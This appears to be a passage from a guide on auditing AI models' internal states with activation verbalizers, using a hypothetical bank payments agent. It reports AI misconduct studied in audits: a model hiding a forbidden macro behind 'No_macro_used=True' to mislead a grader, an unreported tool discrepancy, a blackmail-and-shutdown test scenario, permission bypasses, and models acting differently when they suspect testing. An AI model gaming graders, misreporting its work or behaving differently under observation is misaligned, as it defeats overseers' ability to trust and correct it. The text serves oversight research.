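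They also reversed the experiment, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, since the target had never learned the facts. LatentQA scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guessing can't easily explain the higher scores.

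The bank's auditor faces the same danger. A verbalizer has learned that "Jane Doe" is a placeholder name, so it may generate a report that model B recognised the name as a placeholder whether or not model B did.

Li and colleagues used small models and did not test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), but the problem extends beyond their two methods. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the possibility of text inversion makes activation oracles hard to evaluate. They released AObench, a set of tests for measuring oracle quality. Their improved training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

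Some readings contain information that is not in the text. The best evidence comes from three models that Torrielli and colleagues trained to conceal a different word each. When the models were given identical passages, the readings of each model included its own hidden word. Reconstructing the passage could not have produced three different words. The verbalizers' training also did not include which model was hiding which word, so the answers could not have come from that training. The words themselves ("moon", "ship" and "snow") were already in the verbalizers' vocabulary, which may be why they succeeded where verbalizers had failed on invented attributes.

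Bazzani and Mossing provide weaker evidence. Their NLA readings helped Qwen3 8B identify an author's native language or a book's period, but Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone, even though the researchers had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. The auditor should therefore use the strongest available model for the text-only baseline, because a weak one makes the readings seem more revealing than they are.

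### Checking claims against the transcript

Part of a reading is usually about the text the model has processed, and the auditor can check that part directly. In the bank's case, "John Smith" is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs produce false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training.

To see which claims deserve more trust, researchers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge whether the texts supported them. For a text about Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that it concerns the Joseon dynasty, a more specific claim might name a king, and the most specific might give an alleged quotation. The texts supported claims about themes more often than claims about details.

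An error about the customer's name therefore doesn't disprove the claim that model B suspected a test. The auditor should remove the name, keep the broader claim for further testing, and record the error, since an overseer may want to know how often this verbalizer invents details.

Repetition is another useful sign that a claim in a reading is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a reading at each of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier readings contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But ten readings that agree are weaker evidence than ten independent readings would be, because attention copies information from token to token and the same verbalizer wrote all ten. If the verbalizer tends to mention tests when there are none, that mistake will recur too.

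The auditor can also sample several answers from a single activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an oracle that was looking for a secret word, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. If the possible answers could be listed in advance, having the oracle score each one directly worked best. If the oracle had to write its answer freely, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence, meaning it most closely matched how often the answers were right. Calibrating this method took only five secret words with known answers. An auditor would need to repeat the calibration on a task closer to the audit, because an oracle that is well calibrated on secret words may be overconfident about motives.

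A verbalizer can score well on accuracy by making only vague claims. Bazzani and Mossing give the example of a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The baseline NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA they had penalised for false claims throughout training produced "likely university setting", which is correct but too vague to help anyone investigating the text. If a developer reports that 90 percent of a verbalizer's claims are accurate, the auditor should ask how specific those claims are.

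All these results concern claims about the text. We have no record of the model's motives against which to check claims about its thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their findings on confabulation don't extend to those claims. A verbalizer that is right about the customer's name could still be wrong about why model B refused.

### The tool that returned 492

To check claims about the model's processing, the auditor needs a method that can fail independently of the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one transcript, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user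 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

The NLA readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and later went back to that answer. A suspicious overseer might think the model had lied about the tool, and some readings did refer to deception and to an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers inferred that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

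They then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each active sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before any tool call, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model's final answer drew on both features, but more strongly on the one for 91, which matched the answer the model had computed itself.

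The graph matches the readings about where 491 came from and was produced without a verbalizer, so the verbalizer probably did not invent that account. The graph offers much less support for the inference about deception, which relies on which tokens had readings that mentioned deception and so assumes that the verbalizer missed nothing at the earlier tokens. If an auditor reported only that "the model represented deception", a board could easily read this as proof of intent. The report should give the token at which the reading appeared and explain that a second method confirmed the source of the answer but not the absence of a plan.

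A second method may have its own blind spots. Šekrst and Geld discuss an attribution graph by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a "Texas" feature that activated before Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had built the graph from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, so it was only a hypothesis about the model itself until they tested it. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". For the arithmetic problem, the equivalent test would be to suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and see whether the model reported 492.

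### Editing the reading and steering with the difference

A reading can accurately describe a state that has no effect on what the model does next. To rule this out, the auditor has to change the state. With an NLA, the auditor can edit the English and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction:

edit direction = activation rebuilt from edited reading − activation rebuilt from original reading

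The auditor scales this direction to length 1 and adds it to the model's activation:

new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (scaled edit direction)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change the couplet's "rabbit" to "mouse", they intervened only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared as a rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This suggests that the edit disturbed the plan without fully replacing it.

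Replacing the activation with the edited version, instead of nudging it, had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", as long as the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. An intervention that does nothing is therefore weak evidence that the reading is false, because the auditor may have intervened at the wrong layer or token.

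The rhyme experiment has another weakness, because the edited reading contained the word "mouse". Steering may have made the model more likely to write about mice even if it had not been planning a rhyme. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" avoids this problem, because it made odd answers more common even though the new wording did not mention odd numbers. The researchers took the readings at the end of the line of code that set the reward, averaged the directions from five edited readings, and repeated the procedure ten times. Every answer was still a number, so the steering had not just garbled the model's output.

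The behaviour was fragile, though. Whether the model gave even or odd answers depended on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward, and tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the model. The researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface. An outside auditor with only a customer account would not have seen the behaviour that the reading explains. To check a developer's experiment, an auditor therefore needs the same checkpoint and sampling settings.

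Šekrst and Geld also propose a weaker interpretation of the result. The edit direction carries the content of the edit, so adding it may be like inserting a sentence into the prompt that says even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to that sentence regardless of what it had represented before. If so, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can write an instruction into the model, but not that the verbalizer had read the model correctly.

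An auditor could test this by asking the model for any number, without mentioning rewards, and adding the same direction. If the answers shifted towards odd numbers, the edit would be acting as a new instruction. If they didn't, the edit would seem to depend on a reward the model already represented.

In the bank's case, the auditor might steer model B from "suspects a safety test" toward "sees an ordinary request" and find that it then makes the transfer. The auditor should add the same direction to model A, which ought to keep refusing, and add random directions of the same size to both models. The auditor could also weaken the test-related direction without adding anything about ordinary requests. If model B makes the transfer under both kinds of steering but not with random directions, and model A refuses throughout, the regulator has good evidence that B's refusal depends on suspecting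 a test.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Readings often imply a cause for the model's behavior. If model B refuses because it treats the request as a test, then removing the signs of a test should lead it to make the transfer. The auditor can write down that prediction, change the prompt and count how often the model makes the transfer. A good explanation should allow more accurate predictions than the transcript alone.

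Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readings do this. They first collected unexpected behaviour from open models responding to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program that called the function randomNum with the values 10 and 2. That call returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the error.

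Thousands of such investigations produced a large set of prompt changes with measured effects. A change counted as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15. Another AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each change would be effective. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

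None of the tools helped. On 1,294 proposed changes for Gemma, adding a tool changed the predicting agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and every result was statistically compatible with no effect. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they varied the number of queries and tokens, used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, had another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool, or gave the agent every NLA reading at once for short transcripts.

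The agent used the tools, but misleading readings cancelled out the benefit of helpful ones. In the randomNum case, an NLA reading described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which helped the agent identify the names as the cause. The readings nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for changes that did affect behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal relationship in only 0.6 percent of cases. An auditor who sees a reading such as "placeholder name; refusing the transfer" has to guess whether the name caused the refusal.

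This seems to conflict with experiments in which verbalizers revealed a hidden word or a planted motive. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted trait stands out because it introduces something absent from the prompt. For example, if readings keep mentioning the moon in a conversation about tax, the auditor has an obvious lead. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the auditor can already see it.

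They also questioned how much the published NLA case studies had depended on the NLA. They described four of the behaviours, including the answers in Russian, the misreported 491 and the planned rhyme, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were both trained before the NLA paper. They did not tell the models the causes. Each model made ten lists of guesses per behaviour. In every case, the cause that the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten lists, and for the 491 it was always the first guess. A list of guesses does not show which one is right, but the readings did not help the agent choose between possible causes either.

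The study is a limited test of auditing tools. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and that a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than these. The researchers also restricted the tools to reading activations, because steering would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

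Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, have included statements such as that a model viewed its bypass of permissions as legitimate. In the post, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass illegitimate, which is a claim about cause. They advise treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" when they depend on tools that read activations. They also warn that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception may reveal little about earlier intent, as with the misreported 491.

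The auditor of a payments agent can often avoid the difficulty by changing the prompt and comparing the responses. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating AI. The auditor can replace Jane Doe with an ordinary name, change nothing else, and collect 30 responses to each version. If model B refuses all 30 times with the placeholder and 4 times with the ordinary name, the regulator doesn't need a reading to know that the name matters. Readings are most useful when the auditor can't change only the suspected cause, for example because they can't remove every sign of a test. This study gives some reason to be cautious about readings in those cases.

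### Evaluation awareness without an answer key

Nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested, but an auditor can create conditions in which that belief should be stronger or weaker and check whether the readings change accordingly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model is given information that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the transcript they examined, the model did not blackmail Kyle or write in its reasoning that it suspected a test. But an NLA reading contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

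To measure how often this happened, the researchers took readings at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used a language model to classify whether each reading referred to an evaluation. Its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 readings. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 readings referred to an evaluation. They then ran three experiments.

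| What changed | Cases compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or ordinary use | 16 evaluations, with real use as a control | Awareness above 5% on 10 evaluations; 4% on coding sessions inside Anthropic |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | 6 evaluations | Rose and fell as predicted on all 6 |
| More realistic prompts | 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, with several differences within the noise |

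In seven of the ten evaluations where awareness exceeded 5 percent, the model's text contained no mention of being tested, so a search of the transcripts would not have detected the awareness. Steering also worked on standard knowledge tests where the model's text showed no sign of awareness. For the realism experiment, Claude rewrote the users' prompts, for example turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it.

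These percentages are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how strongly the model believes anything. They depend heavily on the rule that one reading out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If one reading in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware. At one mistake in 100, about 40 percent would. An auditor who read 200 tokens from one model and 50 from another could find a difference between them where none exists.

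The comparison with ordinary use is also imprecise. The 4 percent comes from 2 of 50 coding sessions, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation that scores 6 percent is therefore not clearly different from ordinary use. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can pick up the topic of evaluation as well as suspicion of being evaluated. It also missed some awareness on the blackmail test, where suspicion appeared more often in the model's text than in the readings, partly because 50 random tokens cover little of a long response.

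Šekrst and Geld object that the state may register only that a prompt looks artificial. This objection applies both to the comparison with ordinary use and to the realistic rewrites. The steering experiment partly addresses it, because the researchers derived the direction from two matched prompts and told the model it was being tested in only one of them. But the direction may represent the topic of testing, which would then appear in the verbalizer's output, rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

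The auditor can reduce the doubt with requests on which the two explanations disagree.

| Request to model B | If the state tracks artificiality | If the state tracks being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder details, with good evidence that real money will move | Strong | Weak |
| Realistic details, with good evidence that no real money will move | Weak | Strong |

The evidence about money should avoid the word "test", or the verbalizer may just repeat it. If the readings change with the evidence rather than with how the request looks, the request's artificiality is a poor explanation for them. It would still be unclear whether the model accepts that it is in a test or only represents that someone implied it. The auditor can reduce this uncertainty by checking whether model B's refusals also change with the evidence.

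Another way to get an answer key is to train a test model to have the trait. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such a model. The researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They present the two options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. They also read activations at three depths in the model. An auditor can copy both precautions with little extra work.

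An auditor should test any method on cases where the correct answer is no. Bazzani and Mossing did this when they used NLAs to detect whether Qwen3 knew it was making up a fact, such as a licence number it could not look up. On transcripts with no invented facts, the method raised a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. An overseer needs this rate to judge how much to trust an alarm.

### Matching the tests to the overseer's question

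An overseer who asks only whether a model contains certain information needs fewer of these tests than one who asks what the model believes. None of the tests can show that something is absent from a model, but the auditor can at least run the whole procedure on test models with planted behaviours and report how often it misses them.

| Question | Tests to run | What a good result supports | What remains open |
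|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Input-only baseline; checks against the transcript; a second method | The state carries the information, and the reading adds to the transcript | Whether the model uses the information |
| Use | Steering, with random directions and a comparison model; prompt changes with predictions made beforehand | The behaviour depends on the information | Other routes to the same behaviour; whether the edit acted as a new instruction |
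| Belief or aim | Conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, including requests that separate it from rival explanations; steering | The state varies as the belief or aim should, and affects behaviour | Whether the model holds the content as true or pursues it as a goal |
| Absence | The full procedure on models with planted behaviours and on clean models | An estimate of how often the procedure misses known cases | Hidden conditions unlike the planted ones |

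## Writing findings for overseers

Suppose the reading of model B has passed its tests. The auditor has removed the invented name "John Smith", and steering the model away from "suspects a safety test" made it carry out transfers it had refused. The regulator will see only a few paragraphs on this, probably next to findings on security and management. An overly strong verb in those paragraphs could mislead the regulator as badly as a false reading.

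### The parts of a finding

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A finding about a model's internals needs more detail, because the reader cannot judge an activation by looking at it. Each such finding should have six parts, shown here with invented results for model B.

1. *The claim.* This is one sentence that could turn out to be false, and it names the version of the model and the conditions. For example: "In the version supplied on 3 March, model B's refusal of unauthorised transfers depends partly on signs that the request is a test."
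2. *The question it answers.* The claim about model B is about use. It doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested, or that it has no other hidden condition.
3. *The raw evidence.* The auditor gives the prompts, the tokens read and the readings in full, including their mistakes. "Readings mentioned a test" could describe 3 readings out of 50 or 45 out of 50, so the finding needs both numbers.
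4. *The tests passed and failed.* Model B refused 200 times out of 200 before steering, 62 times after it, and 197 times when the auditor added random directions. If the auditor tried five layers and only one gave this result, the finding should say so.
5. *The rival explanations.* The direction might represent artificial-looking prompts in general. The auditor states which rivals remain and what test would separate them.
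6. *What the auditor did not examine, or the developer redacted.* Brundage and colleagues ask for the reason as well, such as limited resources, irrelevance or denial of access. An overseer can respond to a shortage of time by paying for more work, but has to take a refusal up with the developer.

The fourth part is the easiest to distort, because an auditor who has seen the results can present the successful test as the one that mattered all along. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results.

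Šekrst and Geld would also split the text of each NLA reading into two fields. One holds the words that identify the state, such as "placeholder customer name, request to move money". The other holds the words that describe what the state does, such as "the assistant is refusing because it suspects a test". Reconstruction supports only the identifying words, so they would mark the second field as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention. In an audit, they would keep it out of the record until then.

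They also want the report to include the verbalizer's rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often its claims about the model's processing are false. If 30 of 100 checkable claims are false, the reader should assume that at least 30 percent of the uncheckable ones are too. This warning is sensible, but the true rate may be lower for some claims. NLAs make more mistakes about details than about themes, so a rate dominated by invented names could overstate the risk that a broad claim about a test is false. The auditor can avoid this by reporting separate rates for broad and specific claims.

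### An experiment with irrelevant evidence

A finding can have all its parts and still cite evidence that doesn't support it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how often this happens when an AI model writes the report, using 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. For each passage, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify who must do what, quote the passage and cite any supplied evidence that supported its findings.

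The passage, the instructions and the auditing model stayed the same while the evidence changed. The internal evidence came from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. There were ten conditions, which produced 600 reports:

- the passage alone;
- surface evidence, meaning sentences that a keyword count picked out of the passage;
- one of four kinds of internal evidence: labelled sparse-autoencoder features, logit-lens tokens, results of steering, or short descriptions that stood in for a verbalizer's readings;
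- raw feature labels that no person had revised;
- all four kinds of internal evidence combined;
- the combined internal evidence together with the surface evidence;
- the combined internal evidence from a different passage, without any warning of the switch.

Five reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports. They then scored the 240 reports from the four main conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its claims to the passage. Misuse measures how much a report relies on irrelevant evidence or overinterprets evidence, so a low score is better.

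| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 9.65 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports written with internal evidence had more than twice as many citations but were less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases. Correctness hardly changed, probably because the auditing model could always read the passage. The reports had almost as many citations when the evidence came from a different passage, so an overseer should not treat a high number of citations as a sign that a report is well supported.

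It was often hard to tell from a report's conclusions that it cited evidence from the wrong passage. Of the 60 reports that did this, 39 scored 4 for correctness and 5, the worst score, for misuse. Only 3 of the 39 warned that their evidence was weak. In one case, the passage required inspectors to keep what they learned confidential and gave the public a way to complain. The report described part of the confidentiality duty correctly but cited internal evidence about transparency that came from a different passage. It would have passed an automatic check that every citation led to a real entry in the evidence file.

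Yoo attributes much of the problem to readable labels. Labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" could seem to fit almost any policy. When the auditing model had all four kinds of internal evidence, it cited 93 percent of the available sparse-autoencoder entries but only 3 percent of the steering entries. When the evidence came from the wrong passage, it cited 96 percent of the autoencoder entries.

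A separate experiment suggests that those labels may have had little to do with Gemma's answers. Yoo tested which activations affected Gemma's answers to short multiple-choice questions by replacing individual activations with ones from a different version of the question. For questions about whether a rule was binding, only activations at the last token of the prompt, in layers 7 and 8, passed the test. None passed when Yoo reworded the prompt, and none passed for questions about which body had authority. The test used only six pairs of questions of each kind.

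Combining surface and internal evidence gave the most useful reports. This supports putting a reading next to the part of the transcript it concerns, so the reader can compare them. But the combined file also had about 23 entries, versus about 3 for surface evidence alone, and Yoo does not claim to know which difference mattered. Misuse was also higher than with surface evidence alone in all 60 cases.

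The experiment had one researcher, one small auditing model and one small target. Yoo did not check the quality of the feature labels or steering directions, so some of the misuse may reflect bad evidence rather than careless reading. The figure of 39 is also uncertain. Two reviewers scored a subset of 20 cases and gave the same correctness score only 48 percent of the time, though their scores were usually within a point of each other. Another 20 of the wrong-passage reports scored 3 for correctness, just below the cut-off.

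The results also may not carry over to an audit of a model, because the policy passage studied here contained the right answer, and the regulator has no such text for model B. Internal evidence could therefore be more useful in that audit, but irrelevant evidence could also do more damage, since nothing else would keep the conclusion roughly right.

### How an auditor can use a shuffled control

In Yoo's shuffled control, the evidence comes from the wrong passage. An auditor can run the same control on its own report before sending it to an overseer.

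For the bank's audit, a colleague would prepare two evidence files in the same format. One would contain model B's readings, probe scores and steering results, and the other would contain model A's, labeled as B's. Two writers would each receive one file and the same transcripts, in which both models refuse in the same words. Neither writer would know which model's results they had.

If both writers report that the refusals depend on recognising a test, at least one of them isn't basing the conclusion on the evidence, because A's file shows that steering did not change the behaviour. If only the writer with B's file reports the dependence, the difference is probably due to the evidence. One pair of drafts could agree or differ by chance, so the auditor should repeat the exercise on several findings, giving the wrong file to different writers.

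The substitute file has to come from a case in which the finding is false. Readings from another of model B's refusals might support the same conclusion, in which case a writer who accepted them would not have made a mistake. The substitute also can't be obviously unrelated, because a file about poetry, for example, would test only whether the writer had opened it.

An AI agent that drafts findings is easier to test than a person, because the auditor can start it afresh with each file and repeat the comparison many times. People who know that some files are wrong will probably read more carefully than usual, so their results may look too good. The control tests only whether the writer uses the evidence. It could still miss a verbalizer's false reading of model B, because the writer would correctly take the reading to be about model B.

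### Better decisions or only more confidence

Yoo did not test whether irrelevant evidence would fool human auditors, and an overseer's reaction to a report matters at least as much as a language model's. Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when something is wrong, not by whether it satisfies the expert. In his example, an AI system suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and explains that it linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that iron deficiency appears differently in this patient's group and can reject the suggestion. If the system had reported only that it was 90 percent confident, the doctor could not have checked its reasoning.

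The criterion is a proposal, not a measured result, but there is some reason to think satisfaction would be a poor substitute for it. Šekrst and Geld cite research by Geld (2024) in which people judged whether an artificial agent was genuine from cues such as politeness and responsiveness, which its designer controls. Readers may likewise give a reading undeserved credit because it is fluent.

An auditor could test how its readings of a model's internal representations affect the people who will use its reports. The regulator's staff would decide whether to approve a series of test models, some with planted behaviours and some without, for which the auditor knows the right decision. They would see only the transcript in some cases, the transcript with a true reading in others, and the transcript with a false reading in the rest. They would also record how confident they were in each decision.

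| Material supplied | Right decisions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 60% | 65% |
| Transcript and a true reading | 80% | 85% |
| Transcript and a false reading | 35% | 85% |

With these invented figures, readings would improve decisions overall as long as fewer than about 44 percent of them were false. But the staff would be just as confident when a reading had misled them. The auditor could then try a different format, such as one with the failed tests next to the claim, and see whether decisions improve when readings are false. A format that raises confidence without improving those decisions is worse than the one it replaces, even if the staff prefer it.

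### "Thinks", "believes" and "wants"

Describing a finding in mental terms makes it easy to understand but can add claims that the auditor never tested. In its May 2026 announcement of NLAs, Anthropic wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that NLAs indicated Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. That percentage depends on counting a transcript as aware from as few as one reading out of 50, a threshold that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call arbitrary, so the word "aware" overstates what was measured.

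Press accounts went further. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* described a method for "directly reading" Claude's internal thoughts and reported that two models "appeared to underreport the frequency of safety testing". Anthropic had written that, according to NLAs, the models did not always say so when they believed they were being tested. A regulator who relied on the article might look for falsified test records.

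Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement for this kind of language and call the paper careful. They worry that a regulator who has read such accounts will treat a reading as the model's testimony, or the lack of a reading as proof of innocence. The paper has more caveats than the announcement, but it also uses words for mental states. Its abstract describes cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and a later passage mentions the model's "latent belief".

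A verbalizer trained on the warm-start summaries may describe a state as a thought because of that training. To produce the summaries, the researchers asked Claude what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", and they acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". An auditor who quotes a reading should therefore write "the verbalizer produced these words" rather than "the model thought".

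Often the transcript supports a strong statement without describing the model's mental state. In the pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after its instructions had forbidden macros, and it wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA readings described this as a trick to mislead the task's grader, and Anthropic's announcement described the model as "internally thinking about how to avoid detection". An overseer can see from the script alone that the model broke the rule and recorded that it had not. The readings add a possible motive, which the report should present separately.

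| Draft wording | What it adds without support | Wording that the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Model B knew it was being tested. | That the model held this to be true | Model B's internal state differed between test-like and ordinary requests. |
| Model B wanted to pass the test. | A goal that the model would pursue in other ways | Model B refused when the request looked like a test and made the transfer when it did not. |
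| Model B lied about its reason. | That it represented the real reason and meant to mislead | Model B gave lack of consent as its reason, but its refusal depended on signs of a test. |

If a report bans mental words altogether, a board member who reads that "a direction in layer 40 covaries with evaluation-related inputs" will probably either ignore the finding or privately translate it as "the model knows". It is better for the auditor to choose the plain wording and state its limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, call their measure "NLA-measured awareness" and say separately that the model's belief is not directly observable. A report could define such a name once and use it throughout, as long as the summary doesn't shorten it to "awareness".

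### One finding in three versions

The case in which Claude Opus 4.6 told a user 491 after a rigged tool had returned 492 is easy to report badly. An auditor who wanted to get a board's attention might write:

> Claude Opus 4.6 knew what the tool had returned, decided to hide it and lied to the user. A reading of the model's thoughts confirms that it intended to deceive.

The readings showed no sign of such a decision before the answer. "Lied" also implies that the user received a wrong answer, but 491 was correct.

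An auditor worried about criticism might instead write:

> We found patterns in the internal representations that may be relevant to how tool outputs are reported. These results are preliminary.

This version would be true whatever the audit had found, so the board would not learn from it what the model did or whether to worry about it.

An adequate version takes up more room, mostly because it separates what the transcript shows from what the auditor inferred.

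| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a test before release, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the user its own answer, 491, and did not mention that the tool had returned 492. Internal evidence indicates that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. |
| Question answered | Presence of the earlier answer, with some evidence of use. The finding does not establish an intention to deceive. |
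| Evidence | The transcript shows the tool's result and the reply. NLA readings contain the answer 491 before the tool call. They refer to deception only at the token where the model answers. |
| Tests | An attribution graph, which does not rely on the verbalizer, linked the reply more strongly to the earlier 491 than to the tool's 492. The finding includes no test in which researchers suppressed the earlier answer. |
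| Rival explanations | The model may have treated the tool's result as an error and corrected it. It may have kept quiet because its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from users for security reasons. The readings may also have missed an earlier plan to mislead. |
| Not examined or redacted | Anthropic redacted the instructions, so outside readers cannot judge how far they explain the silence. One transcript does not show how often the behaviour occurs. |
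| Recommendation | Before an agent handles payments, compare its tool records with what it tells customers over a large number of tasks. |

A reader who knew only that the model didn't mention the discrepancy would find deception more likely than one who also knew that the model's instructions treated the tool's output as confidential. The instructions also required the model to report results accurately, so they did not clearly permit it to leave out the discrepancy.

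The recommendation holds whatever the model's motive. If a payments agent replaces a bank's records with its own calculation, the customer can lose money even if the model did not mean to mislead anyone. The bank can check for such replacements by comparing two logs, without access to the model's activations.

Most board members will read only a summary, and summary writers cut qualifications first. Two sentences would be enough to state the finding with its important qualification: "The model gave its own answer in place of a tool's result and did not tell the user. The evidence does not show whether it meant to mislead."

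## Deciding whether the audit is adequate

The finding about model B is enough for the regulator to refuse the bank's application, because one confirmed fault is reason to keep a model away from customers' money. Suppose the developer then retrains the model, and the same auditor, using the same tools, finds nothing wrong. The regulator needs much more from this second report, since approving the model means relying on the fault being gone. An audit can only be adequate for a particular decision. Before reading the report, the overseer should write down the decision and how large a remaining risk would change it.

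### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The assurance standard ISAE 3000 requires accountants to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. The text reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. If a verbalizer mentions tests regardless of which activation it receives, 10,000 of its readings are no better evidence than ten.

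The standard also gives some rules of thumb. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is usually more reliable than evidence they infer, so watching the model make a forbidden transfer is stronger evidence than a reading about why it might. Consistent evidence of different kinds usually gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. A reading, a steering result and a change of prompt that all agree therefore give more assurance than three readings.

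ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied". For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error.

The second wording suits an audit of model internals that finds no faults, but an auditor who had barely looked could also use it truthfully. The standard therefore requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which means raising users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. It also calls for a more detailed summary of the work than reasonable assurance does, because readers can't interpret "we found nothing" without knowing how hard the auditor looked. For an audit of internals, that summary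 should include how often the method misses real faults.

### The level an audit of internals can support now

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Feasible from | Cost |
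|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus token probabilities and chains of thought | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, with safeguards removable | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
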